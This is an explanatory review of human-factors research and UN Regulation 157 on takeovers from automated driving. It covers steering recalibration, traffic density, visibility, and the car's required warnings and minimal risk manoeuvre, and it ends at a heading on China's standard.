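If a driver switches on the automation in a queue moving at 60 km/h and takes over at 120 km/h, the same turn of the wheel produces four times the sideways acceleration. Tyre slip makes the difference smaller in a real car, but the driver still has to steer more gently than at 60 km/h.

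In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested such a change in a real car. Kubota (2016) reported in Stanford News that 22 drivers repeatedly drove a 15-second course with a lane change, and that the car drove itself back to the start each time. After four runs, the experimenters changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, which made the steering 7.5 times as sensitive. By the formula above, that is like speeding up from 44 to 120 km/h.

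The drivers knew the steering had changed and could try it out on a straight before the lane change. They still wobbled, although none missed the turns. When the original steering returned, they turned the wheel too little. Evidently, knowing that the car will respond differently isn't enough for drivers to judge how far to turn the wheel.

Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, estimate that drivers in Russell's experiment took one to two minutes to recover. Recovery could be quicker on an ordinary road, because few real changes are as abrupt, or it could be slower, because drivers don't repeat the same lane change ten times.

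Mole, Markkula and colleagues also tested whether drivers can adjust their steering just by watching the road. In a simulator, they made the ground appear to pass 50% faster or slower than the car was moving. When the 20 participants saw this false speed while driving manually, they steered off line. When they saw it only while the car steered itself, their steering afterwards showed no reliable bias, so they had apparently not adjusted to it. The automated periods lasted only 10 to 12 seconds, and people might learn more from a longer ride. But if the result holds, watching the road prepares drivers better for the traffic than for the steering.

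A driver who expects the wrong gain has to make a series of corrections. Suppose a driver is 1 metre left of the lane centre and tries to remove the whole error in one movement, but the car responds 1.5 times as strongly as expected. The car ends up 50 centimetres to the right, then 25 to the left, then about 12 to the right. By the formula above, driving only 22% faster than the driver is used to would produce this stronger response. If the car responded twice as strongly as expected, it would swing from side to side until the driver adjusted. Real drivers settle faster than this because they correct themselves partway through a movement.

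### Late starts and chained corrections

Drivers who start late also have to steer harder. In a smooth lane change, the peak sideways acceleration is about 2π × the sideways distance ÷ the duration squared. Moving over by 3.5 metres in three seconds produces a peak of 2.4 m/s². Doing so in two seconds more than doubles the peak, to 5.5 m/s².

Dinparastdjadid models how such a manoeuvre unfolds, building on a steering model by Salvucci and Gray. At each moment, the simulated driver responds to two angles. The near angle shows how far the car is from the centre of its lane, judged at a point six metres ahead. The far angle is the difference between the car's heading and the direction of the road. The rule is

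change in wheel angle = −(a × change in far angle + b × change in near angle + c × near angle × time step) + d × previous wheel angle

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are gains, and *d* represents the limits of human arms, which can't move the wheel instantly.

Without changes, this rule fails for a car in the middle of its lane with a wreck ahead, because both angles are zero and the simulated driver never steers. Dinparastdjadid's model therefore measures the angles from the centre of the next lane once the driver decides to change lanes. In one recorded takeover, this suddenly put the car 11 feet (3.4 metres) from the new target. The near angle became about 29 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for an everyday error of 30 centimetres, so the model turned the wheel by a large amount. If the gains are too high for the car's speed, the car swings past the new lane centre and the driver has to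 steer back.

The model reproduces the shape of the steering, but it requires the start time of the lane change as an input. Dinparastdjadid illustrates the fit with only two takeovers.

Dinparastdjadid measures overcorrection by counting how often one swing of the steering wheel is followed by another of more than 5 degrees. If the wheel swings 12 degrees left, 8 right, 6 left and 3 right, the count is two, because the swings of 8 and 6 degrees each follow another swing and the last one is too small to count. A driver who turns the wheel once and then lets it return to the centre scores zero.

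Dinparastdjadid applied this and other measures to 235 takeovers from the Iowa simulator in which a slow or stopped car blocked the lane. Most drivers braked first and then changed lanes. Those who took over later changed lanes faster, and steering angles were largest with the three-second budget. Most of the crashes and road departures also happened with that budget, especially when another vehicle had hidden the stopped car. With three seconds, most failures involved drivers who took more than about 1.5 seconds to respond. The measurements ended three seconds after the budget ran out, so they cover the abrupt part of the manoeuvre but not any later settling.

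### Does the driver have to be steady before the hazard?

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* recommends a time budget of at least roughly the takeover time plus the settling time. With a takeover time of three seconds and the paper's settling time of 8 to 10 seconds, that is 11 to 13 seconds. The Leeds figure would raise it to about 40 seconds, or 1.3 kilometres at 120 km/h, which is much too far for a car's sensors to detect a hidden wreck.

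Most hazards don't demand that much, and the requirement depends on the manoeuvre:

- **Braking in lane:** the driver only has to keep the car between the lines, so a little weaving does no harm.
- **Changing lanes around an obstacle:** the driver has to finish the main steering movement in time without overshooting into the lane beyond. Smaller corrections can wait until the car has passed the obstacle.
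- **Driving through a narrow gap or an unmarked curve:** the driver has to steer accurately at the hazard itself, so most of the settling must come first.
- **Taking over on a clear road:** the driver can settle after the handover, provided that no tight bend or merge follows immediately.

Drivers may not need 40 seconds even to steer through a narrow gap. Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 Volvo employees take over a real car on a test track and steer through a layout of traffic cones at 60 to 70 km/h. The takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. Nobody crashed, and drivers began to steer at least as early as when they had been driving manually, though they went slightly faster and accelerated a little harder. However, they had practised the layout, and the same gap at 120 km/h would leave less room for error.

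When the time budget is shorter than the settling time, the car can keep helping the driver after the handover. Pampel and colleagues suggest lane departure warnings and feedback through the steering wheel. This support would be most useful in the first half-minute, when a driver facing a second hazard would still be adjusting to the car.

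## How traffic complexity changes the time needed

Gold and colleagues left the lane next to the simulated crash empty in their BMW simulator experiment, so drivers could steer around the wreck as soon as they saw it. When there are other cars in that lane, drivers have to judge how fast those cars are going, then fit between them or brake. The measured delay to the first input varies across experiments, from none to nearly a second. The results are more consistent in showing that traffic makes the rest of the takeover harder.

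### The parts of complexity

Scharfe, Zeeb and Russwinkel (2020), in *The Impact of Situational Complexity and Familiarity on Takeover Quality*, mainly measure the complexity of a traffic situation by the number of relevant objects around the car. They add that weather, road structure and relative speed can contribute. Whether the driver has a free lane to escape into also matters, which gives five parts:

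- **Vehicles nearby:** the driver has to look at every car that matters.
- **Free escape lanes:** without one, the driver has to brake or wait before steering.
- **Speed differences:** a much faster car behind can close a gap while the driver is still deciding.
- **Visibility:** fog or a truck ahead can hide the hazard for part of the time budget.
- **Road layout:** on a bend, the driver has to steer just to stay in lane.

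On real roads, the parts of traffic complexity tend to change together. Heavy traffic puts more cars around the driver, fills the lanes the driver could escape into and blocks the view. An experimenter who changes several of these at once can't tell from the results which one made the takeover harder.

### Vehicles per kilometre of lane or of road

Traffic density is the number of vehicles per kilometre. For a single lane, it converts directly into the distance between cars:

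average spacing in metres = 1,000 ÷ vehicles per kilometre in that lane

| Vehicles per km in one lane | Average spacing, front to front | Time between cars at 80 km/h | Time between cars at 120 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 200 m | 9.0 s | 6.0 s |
| 10 | 100 m | 4.5 s | 3.0 s |
| 20 | 50 m | 2.3 s | 1.5 s |
| 30 | 33 m | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |

Some researchers count vehicles in one lane and others count them across the whole carriageway, so similar density figures can describe very different traffic. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, set the boundary between low and high density at 20 vehicles per kilometre. They cite an earlier experiment with densities of 0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre, but those figures were for each neighbouring lane. Li and colleagues counted every vehicle within 500 metres of the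 obstacle, in both directions along a five-lane carriageway. Their simulated traffic never exceeded 30 vehicles per kilometre, so their "high density" averages only four to six vehicles per kilometre in each lane, which is less than the 10 in the earlier experiment's lightest traffic, apart from its empty road.

### When both neighbouring lanes are full

Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues tested 48 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator for their 2014 paper, *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality*. Each driver came upon a crash four times, always seven seconds ahead at 120 km/h. The crash was in the middle lane two of those times, once with both side lanes empty and once with a row of cars in each, at about 30 vehicles per kilometre.

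One group of 16 drivers did a memory task while driving manually. A second group did the same task while the car drove itself, and a third did a visual search task that took their eyes off the road. The table compares the two middle-lane crashes.

| | Manual driving | Automated, memory task | Automated, visual task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First deliberate input, side lanes empty | 1.87 s | 2.41 s | 2.21 s |
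| First deliberate input, side lanes full | 2.32 s | 2.92 s | 2.71 s |
| Minimum time to collision, side lanes empty | 3.45 s | 3.35 s | 2.64 s |
| Minimum time to collision, side lanes full | 1.99 s | 1.50 s | 1.40 s |
| Peak braking, side lanes empty | 3.2 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| Peak braking, side lanes full | 9.5 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² |
| Drivers who crashed, side lanes full | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

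When the lanes were full, drivers responded about half a second later and braked two to three times as hard. Fifteen of the 48 drivers crashed, compared with four crashes in the 144 runs without traffic. The times to collision understate the danger because they leave out drivers who crashed.

Radlmayr and colleagues attribute the slower responses mainly to drivers having to notice the other vehicles and choose what to do. Choosing seems to matter at least as much as noticing, because the manual drivers had been watching the road all along, yet full lanes delayed them almost as much as they delayed drivers who had to look up from a task. The delay is uncertain, though, because in the pairwise tests, response times with full lanes differed significantly only from those for a crash in the right lane with no traffic.

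Braking alone could have prevented most of these crashes. A driver in the visual-task group who began braking at the average time of 2.71 seconds still had 143 metres left, enough to stop with constant braking at 3.9 m/s². Even a driver who first braked after five seconds could have stopped in time by braking at 8.3 m/s², about the peak deceleration these drivers reached. The drivers who crashed may have braked too gently at first, or steered into a lane that wasn't free.

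Practice may also explain part of the difference. Radlmayr and colleagues do not mention varying the order of the four situations, and they list the one with full lanes first. If drivers also met it first, they had less practice for it than for the other three. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first.

### Zero, ten and twenty vehicles per kilometre

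Thirty vehicles per kilometre in one lane is extreme at 120 km/h, because traffic at that speed becomes unstable above about 18. A later simulator experiment at the Technical University of Munich used more ordinary densities. Half of its 72 participants were young adults, and the other half were mostly in their sixties. Three times, each participant encountered a broken-down car seven seconds ahead, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre in the neighbouring lanes. The experimenters varied the order of the densities.

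| Vehicles per km in each neighbouring lane | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean takeover time | 2.57 s | 3.42 s | 3.51 s |
| Standard deviation of takeover time | 1.02 s | 1.28 s | 1.20 s |
| Mean minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.72 s | 1.59 s |

Traffic delayed drivers' first deliberate input by nearly a second but did not change when they put their hands on the wheel. It also led to significantly more crashes. With traffic and the usual seven-second time budget, more than about one takeover in ten ended in a crash. Körber and colleagues used the same experiment for their 2016 paper on age, so the two papers are not independent evidence about traffic density.

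Almost all of the delay came with the first ten vehicles per kilometre. Going from 10 to 20 added only 0.09 seconds, and none of the measures differed significantly between those two densities. One possible reason is that a driver moving into a gap mainly has to consider the cars in front of and behind it, regardless of how many others there are. The results therefore don't support designing for a fixed delay per vehicle. The experiment also doesn't show how the delay grows between zero and ten vehicles per kilometre.

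Drivers may have started later because they were checking the traffic, but they still crashed more often, so any extra checking didn't make up for the harder situation.

The traffic left room for a lane change but little margin for error. The neighbouring cars drove at the same speed as the automated car, which was beside the middle of a gap when the request came. If all the cars were 4.5 metres long, a driver who moved straight across would have had about 45 metres to each of the cars in front and behind at the lower density, and about 20 metres, or 0.6 seconds at 120 km/h, at the higher density. A driver who braked first would have dropped back from the middle of the gap towards the car behind.

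### Too many cars, or nowhere to go?

Du and colleagues argue that experiments like these can't show whether density itself causes the hard braking and crashes. Adding cars to the neighbouring lanes gives drivers more to take in, but it also leaves them fewer places to go, and either could be the cause.

The remedy depends on whether drivers are overloaded with information or have nowhere to steer. A display that picks out the important cars might help with overload, but drivers with no gap to steer into need more distance or a car that starts braking by itself.

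The objection applies fully to the experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, who filled both escape lanes with traffic. It is weaker for the Munich experiment, where there was always a gap alongside, but the higher density still halved the space between cars.

To separate the two explanations, Du and colleagues put all the other traffic on the opposite side of the road, so drivers could always avoid an obstacle by moving into the adjacent lane on their own side. The 80 drivers met either no oncoming vehicles or 15 per kilometre.

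| Average over both levels of the memory game | No oncoming traffic | 15 oncoming vehicles per km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover time | 2.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Peak acceleration | 2.9 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Minimum time to collision, 4 s warning | 1.4 s | 1.3 s |
| Minimum time to collision, 7 s warning | 3.3 s | 2.7 s |

Oncoming traffic did not significantly affect takeover time or how hard drivers braked and steered, but it significantly reduced the minimum time to collision in events that required a lane change. Du and colleagues think drivers took longer to decide. Since the drivers' first input came no later, any extra deciding must have happened after they had begun to act.

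Du and colleagues conclude that traffic density alone doesn't make drivers brake or steer harder, but a lack of escape paths does. The first claim is well supported for oncoming traffic, but they didn't test the second, because they never blocked the escape lane. Testing it would take an experiment with four conditions, combining few or many nearby cars with a free or blocked escape lane.

Oncoming cars are also easy to ignore, because a driver who moves around a cyclist into a free lane doesn't have to fit between them or match their speed. The result may therefore mean only that cars don't delay the driver when they don't affect the manoeuvre. Twenty cars in the lane the driver wants to enter could still take longer to assess than five, even if there is a usable gap in both cases.

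In the experiment, traffic also seemed to affect drivers before the request. With oncoming traffic, drivers playing the easier memory game looked up about 0.9 seconds after the request, while those playing the harder one took 1.3 seconds. Without traffic, the difficulty of the game made no significant difference. Du and colleagues suggest that drivers with attention to spare were already watching the busier road.

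*Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would set each time budget by looking up similar past takeovers. It would record the surrounding traffic, including its density, separately from the cause of the request, such as one or two closed lanes. Mostafavi and colleagues are still validating the system.

### A worked example of finding a gap

A simple calculation shows how a full lane can lengthen the manoeuvre as well as delay the first input. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a wreck, and traffic in the only free lane is moving at 80 km/h. The cars in that lane are evenly spaced, and the driver will move over only if these conditions hold:

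- There are at least 20 metres to the car behind and 20 metres to the car in front, or 0.9 seconds at 80 km/h.
- There are another 10 metres in front, so that the driver can lose the extra 20 km/h gently after moving over, at about 1.5 m/s².

If every car is 5 metres long, the lane change needs 60 metres from the front of one car to the front of the next. That is 50 metres of clear road (20 + 20 + 10) plus two car lengths.

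At 10 vehicles per kilometre, the cars are 100 metres apart. The driver can move over from 40 of every 100 metres, so a usable gap is open 40% of the time. The driver passes the slower traffic at 5.6 metres per second, so each gap stays open for 7.2 seconds and the next opens 10.8 seconds later. A driver who looks up when there is no gap waits 5.4 seconds on average, which is longer than most of these drivers have.

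At 20 vehicles per kilometre, the cars are only 50 metres apart, and no gap is usable until the driver brakes to 80 km/h, the speed of the other cars. The driver then no longer needs the extra 10 metres that the speed difference required, and the car just fits into the middle of a 50-metre space.

Now suppose the car is 194 metres, or seven seconds, from the wreck when the request comes, and the driver brakes at 3 m/s² when there is no gap. Slowing to 80 km/h takes 1.9 seconds. The table shows the time left for the lane change and the peak sideways acceleration needed to move over by 3.5 metres in that time. The second row adds 0.9 seconds to the takeover time, roughly the delay in the Munich experiment.

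| First input | Usable gap alongside | No usable gap, brake to 80 km/h first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 3.0 s | 4.0 s left, 1.4 m/s² | 2.9 s left, 2.6 m/s² |
| After 3.9 s | 3.1 s left, 2.3 m/s² | 1.8 s left, 6.9 m/s² |

Either problem alone leaves the driver about three seconds, enough for a brisk lane change, but the two together leave only 1.8 seconds, which requires a violent swerve. A designer who allowed for slower reactions in traffic but not for the extra braking would underestimate the lost time by more than half.

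Even this assumes that the space is beside the car once it has slowed down. If the driver has to drop back another 25 metres, that takes a further 4.5 seconds at 20 km/h below the speed of the lane. It is then safer to stop behind the wreck, which needs constant braking of 3.5 m/s² if the driver starts three seconds after the request, or 4.5 m/s² if they start after 3.9 seconds. The seven-second budget is long enough to stop if the driver gives up on the lane change early and nobody is following too closely.

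Real cars aren't evenly spaced, and this softens the contrast between the two densities. If they were scattered at random along the lane, the share of the time with a usable gap would be

share = e^(−vehicles per metre × 60 metres)

which gives 55% at 10 vehicles per kilometre and 30% at 20. Drivers in the denser traffic would then sometimes find a gap, and drivers in the lighter traffic would still often find none. This may be one reason why the regression models in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* predicted takeover times and crashes accurately but braking only moderately well. Density describes the average spacing, while a driver's decision to brake depends on the cars that happen to be alongside.

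### Denser traffic with three or five seconds' warning

Li and colleagues tracked drivers for longer after the first response, and traffic density made the most difference in that later period. They tested 40 people aged 22 to 37 in a desktop simulator. The car was travelling at 88 km/h, other traffic at 60 km/h, and a crashed vehicle lay across two of the five lanes. Drivers pressed a button to take over, went around the crash, returned to their original lane and switched the automation back on.

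| | Fewer than 20 vehicles per km, 5 s | More than 20 vehicles per km, 5 s | Fewer than 20 vehicles per km, 3 s | More than 20 vehicles per km, 3 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request to button press | 1.10 s | 1.03 s | 0.94 s | 0.88 s |
| Button press to return to original lane | 6.9 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 s | 9.7 s |
| Return to lane to automation back on | 2.9 s | 4.5 s | 4.4 s | 7.2 s |
| Average speed before returning to lane | 65 km/h | 53 km/h | 53 km/h | 45 km/h |

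Drivers pressed the button slightly sooner in denser traffic, though the difference wasn't significant. They then took about two seconds longer to get around the crash and back into their lane. They also braked more often and drove more slowly, as one would expect if they had to wait for gaps. The delay was about the same with either warning.

A designer shouldn't simply add those two seconds to the time budget, because they include the return to the original lane, after the driver has passed the crash. With three seconds' warning, most of the 7.6 or 9.7 seconds must have come after the car would have hit the obstacle. The last stage is even less relevant because it ended when drivers chose to switch the automation back on, so its length may partly reflect lost trust, as Li and colleagues suggest.

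The experiment may also understate how difficult dense traffic is. Li and colleagues deleted the data from any run that ended in a collision, so the averages exclude the worst takeovers. They acknowledge that they controlled the number of vehicles around the obstacle but not the local density at each stage of the takeover. Two drivers in the same condition could therefore have faced very different gaps in traffic.

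### Familiar situations and relevant vehicles

Scharfe-Scherf and Russwinkel (2021), in *Familiarity and Complexity during a Takeover in Highly Automated Driving*, counted only the vehicles that mattered for the right manoeuvre. This may be a better approach than counting every car if drivers need to consider only a few of them. The 20 participants played a quiz in a car travelling at 120 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway. No emergency followed the takeover request. Drivers had to follow a faster car ahead, overtake a slower one, or move right if the right lane was free, as German law requires. They said their decision aloud, and the experimenter pressed a key to record the time.

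| Relevant vehicles | Right manoeuvre | Mean decision time | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Move right | 7.4 s | 6.6 s |
| 1 | Move right | 6.5 s | 5.6 s |
| 2 | Follow or overtake | 5.8 s | 4.9 s |
| 3 | Follow | 6.1 s | 4.9 s |
| 6 | Overtake | 8.7 s | 5.8 s |

Scharfe-Scherf and Russwinkel fitted a straight line to decision times and report that they rose significantly with the number of relevant vehicles, but the averages don't follow a straight line. Drivers decided faster with two vehicles than with none, and only the scene with six had a longer mean decision time than the empty road. The median was shorter with six vehicles than with none.

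This is probably because the manoeuvre changed along with the number of vehicles. On an empty road, drivers only had to act because of the keep-right rule, while with a car ahead that was 40 km/h slower, they had to decide promptly. The comparison therefore mixes complexity with urgency. The number of vehicles explained only 2% of the variation in decision time.

Most drivers dealt with the six-vehicle scene about as quickly as with the others, but a few took far longer. The mean time for that scene was almost three seconds above the median, and the standard deviation was 5.5 seconds, the largest of any scene.

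Familiarity had a clearer effect. Each driver met every scene three times, and the mean decision time fell from 7.9 seconds to 6.4 and then 5.7. Drivers rated the scenes as less demanding with repetition and more demanding with more vehicles. Scharfe-Scherf and Russwinkel calculate that this perceived complexity accounts for 63% of the effect of the number of vehicles on decision time. They propose that a car could measure how complex a situation feels to its driver and adapt its help to that. Drivers in their experiment filled in a questionnaire after each takeover, so a real car would need another measure, perhaps one based on eye movements.

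Scharfe and colleagues used videos of the same drivers to rate how well they took over, on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 10 (uncontrolled). Takeovers were slightly worse when there were more relevant vehicles, and the number of these vehicles explained 3% of the variation in ratings. In poorly rated takeovers, drivers kept too little distance, hesitated halfway through a lane change or forgot to signal or look. A weakness of both analyses, and of Wang and colleagues' smartphone experiment, is that they treat repeated takeovers by the same people as independent.

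### Fog, bends and roadside scenery

Poor visibility did not slow drivers' responses to takeover requests in an experiment by Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*. Thirty people watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h, two, three or four seconds behind. At the request, the car ahead kept its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². Each driver did this nine times in clear weather and nine times in fog with 140 metres of visibility, for a total of 540 takeovers.

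Drivers pressed the takeover button after 3.15 seconds in fog and 3.10 seconds in clear weather. They made their first deliberate input another 3.7 seconds later in fog and 4.1 seconds later in clear weather. Neither difference was significant, and fog didn't significantly change the risk of a near miss.

Peng and colleagues offer a good reason for this. The car ahead was at most 89 metres away, so drivers could always see it and its brake lights through the fog. The experiment shows that mild fog doesn't slow the response to a visible hazard, but it didn't test hazards beyond the visible range. With 140 metres of visibility at 120 km/h, a stationary wreck comes into view only 4.2 seconds before impact. A driver given seven seconds' warning couldn't see the wreck for the first 2.8 seconds, even if the car's radar had already detected it.

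Peng and colleagues suspect that fog also led some drivers to misjudge their distance from the car ahead. When that car braked moderately from three or four seconds away, more drivers accelerated in fog than in clear weather. However, the overall effect of fog on how drivers responded was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and the researchers note that earlier experiments with fog had conflicting results.

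The movement of the car ahead had a much larger effect. The time from the button press to the first deliberate input fell from 5.3 seconds when the car ahead kept its speed to 2.7 seconds when it braked hard. Even so, the odds of a near miss (less than 1.5 seconds to collision) were 2.8 times as high with hard braking as with moderate braking. Speed differences can therefore shorten the response and still make the takeover more dangerous.

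There is less evidence about road layout. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues in which drivers responded quickly to urgent signals on straight roads. On curves, they responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones. A driver on a curve has to work out how much to steer before taking the wheel, and a more urgent signal doesn't help them do that. Scenery also seems to matter. In another experiment, takeovers took longer when the background had more and taller objects, although the traffic and the driving task stayed the same.

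### Why the experiments disagree about reaction time

Much of the disagreement comes from what the experimenters changed and which response they timed.

| Experiment | What changed | Response timed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radlmayr and colleagues | Both side lanes full instead of empty | Steering or braking | About +0.5 s |
| Munich, 72 drivers | 10 vehicles per km in each neighbouring lane instead of none | Steering or braking | +0.85 s |
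| Munich, 72 drivers | The same | Hands on the wheel | Not significant |
| Du and colleagues | 15 oncoming vehicles per km instead of none | Steering or pedals | −0.1 s, not significant |
| Li and colleagues | More than 20 vehicles per km over five lanes instead of fewer | Button press | −0.06 s, not significant |
| Peng and colleagues | Fog instead of clear weather | Button press | +0.05 s, not significant |

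Drivers reach for the wheel or a button almost by reflex, so traffic probably doesn't delay that much. Traffic delayed their first deliberate input in both experiments that put cars in the lanes drivers wanted to enter, but not in the one that put cars on the other side of the road. For a motorway emergency that may require a lane change, a reasonable estimate is therefore that traffic delays the average driver's first deliberate input by half a second to a second. This doesn't include time spent braking or waiting for a gap.

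These figures come almost entirely from simulated motorways, where everyone travels in the same direction and drivers choose between braking and changing lanes. On city streets, drivers also have to watch for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles from side roads, and a free lane may lead into a junction. Du and colleagues included urban events, but varied only the oncoming traffic. Gomaa and colleagues compared town and country driving, and recommend earlier requests in heavy traffic whatever the car's speed. Neither experiment shows how many seconds a busy crossing adds. Lower speeds don't make the motorway figures safe to use in cities, because a driver travelling at 50 km/h has only 1.4 seconds before reaching a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.

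## What the rules require and what the car does if nobody responds

In many of the simulator experiments, the driver alone was responsible for avoiding the obstacle. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to do this. The regulation covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond, and the car must keep driving safely during that time.

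### Stopping for a wreck

Paragraph 5.2.4 of the UNECE text requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which the system can run. Paragraph 5.2.5 covers sudden hazards, such as a vehicle that brakes hard or cuts in, or an obstacle that appears without warning. The car must detect the risk of a collision and act to reduce that risk.

This car could easily handle the crash scene from the BMW simulator. At 120 km/h with the wreck 233 metres ahead, constant braking at 2.4 m/s² is enough to stop. The car would need to brake harder than 5 m/s², which the regulation treats as an emergency manoeuvre, only if it had not begun braking by 111 metres, or 3.3 seconds, from the wreck. If the driver kept reading, the car would stop behind the wreck. Laboratory studies conventionally give drivers seven seconds to avoid such a crash, but this car is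 not allowed to leave that task to its driver.

The car's duty has limits. When another vehicle cuts in, the car has to avoid a collision only if the time to collision is longer than

speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment the other vehicle is about 30 centimetres into the lane. For a vehicle that is 40 km/h slower, this comes to 1.3 seconds, or 14 metres. The regulation accepts that the car may not prevent every crash in more extreme conditions, but the system may not switch itself off in them. A manufacturer can't meet the rule by handing the driver a crash that is about to happen.

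The simulator results still matter, because drivers can take over while the car is dealing with the hazard. A driver who looks up, sees a wreck and swerves into the next lane overrides a car that was already stopping safely. The regulation allows the car to weaken or block a steering input that would cause an imminent collision, but doesn't require it to.

### The ten seconds, step by step

Paragraph 5.4 sets a general rule that the request must leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving. The timing depends on the reason for the request.

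For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds of normal driving, then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use. It therefore has to issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit. Measured as in laboratory studies, by the time the car would take to reach the exit at constant speed, the time budget is 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h and 12.1 seconds at 60 km/h. Both are below the 16 to 30 seconds that Tan and Zhang recommend for planned exits, so a manufacturer has good reason to issue the request earlier than the rule requires.

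For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation sets no minimum distance. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects the end of the markings only 100 metres ahead, it reaches that point in 2.8 seconds but must keep driving for the rest of the ten seconds. To provide that time, the designer has to build a car that can slow down or drive for a while without markings.

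If a failure leaves the system unable to meet the regulation, the car must issue the request immediately.

| Seconds after the request | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops films and other activities on its own screens |
| 0 to 10 | Keeps driving, and may slow down but normally doesn't stop |
| 4 at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration if it hasn't already |
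| 10 at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre |
| About 19 | Comes to a standstill, if it was travelling at 130 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² |

Four seconds is this regulation's deadline for the stronger warning, though it may be quoted as the minimum time budget. The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond. Paragraph 5.4 sets no maximum, so a manufacturer may let the car wait longer.

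As an exception, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, failing brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The failure of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else also makes the system unsafe. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures they treat as severe. The regulation does not guarantee the driver a fixed time to take over after these failures, but the car must still try to make a safe handover possible.

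Drivers can also take over while the car is braking, so a slow response doesn't have to end in a crash. A car that waited ten seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² would have been stationary for almost eight seconds by the time the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took over.

### What counts as a response

During a takeover request, the driver can take back control by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating, or by using the switch that turns the system off. The system may also hand over control if the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or if their head is turned mainly towards the driving task.

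This test is much weaker than researchers' measures of situation awareness. A driver who grips the wheel after two seconds and looks straight ahead passes it without having checked a mirror. That driver could then pull out in front of a faster car, as some drivers did in Eriksson and colleagues' simulator.

After the handover, the car must not automatically switch to another system that steers or controls speed. It may keep correcting the steering for a while and gradually reduce this help, which would suit drivers who are still relearning how far to turn the wheel. Emergency braking and similar safety systems must stay on.

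The regulation also covers drivers who fall asleep before any request. The car must monitor for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if that has no effect within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. An empty driver's seat triggers a request after one second, and an unfastened seat belt triggers one immediately.

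If a driver dozes off just after giving the last sign of being awake, these delays could add up to 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, which is about two kilometres at 130 km/h. Monitoring doesn't make the driver available in that time, so the car has to drive that distance without the driver's help.

### Where the car comes to rest

The minimal risk manoeuvre must end in a standstill unless the driver takes over first. The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its current lane. Systems that work above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, but this is not required of slower systems, so some can only stop in their current lane.

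Changing lanes requires care because the car can't predict what drivers behind it will do. It switches on its hazard lights when the manoeuvre begins, replaces them with the indicator for the lane change, and normally waits at least three seconds before starting to change lanes. It should avoid making an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If its sensors detect nobody behind in a normal traffic lane, it must allow for a vehicle just out of range, approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

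In dense traffic there may be no gap that meets these conditions, and the car then has to stop in its own lane. Heavy traffic therefore probably makes a stop in a live lane more likely, and it also leaves other drivers less room to get around the car.

An attentive driver behind the car can cope with the braking. Suppose two cars are travelling one second apart at 120 km/h, and the first brakes at 4 m/s². A second driver who reacts 1.5 seconds later can avoid a collision by braking at about 4.5 m/s². The greater danger is to drivers who arrive later and find a stationary car in a fast lane. They face much the same situation as the manual drivers in the experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, some of whom crashed when both side lanes were full. Hazard lights should help unless a truck hides them.

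The danger is smaller in a slow traffic jam because the drivers behind have more time to stop. The car may still block the lane for a long time, since the system switches off after the stop and the car may not move again until somebody drives it. A driver who has not responded to ten seconds of warnings and then the braking may be asleep or ill, and so unable to clear the lane.

Regulators haven't settled how to judge a poor stopping place. A July 2026 revision of guidance for the newer UN rules on automated driving removed text on the choice of stopping place (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group behind the revision agreed that it would later work on cases where that choice contributes to a collision before the car has moved away. Canada has since proposed naming the lane, the shoulder and a parking space as possible stopping places, and requiring the car to select one.

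### China's mandatory standard

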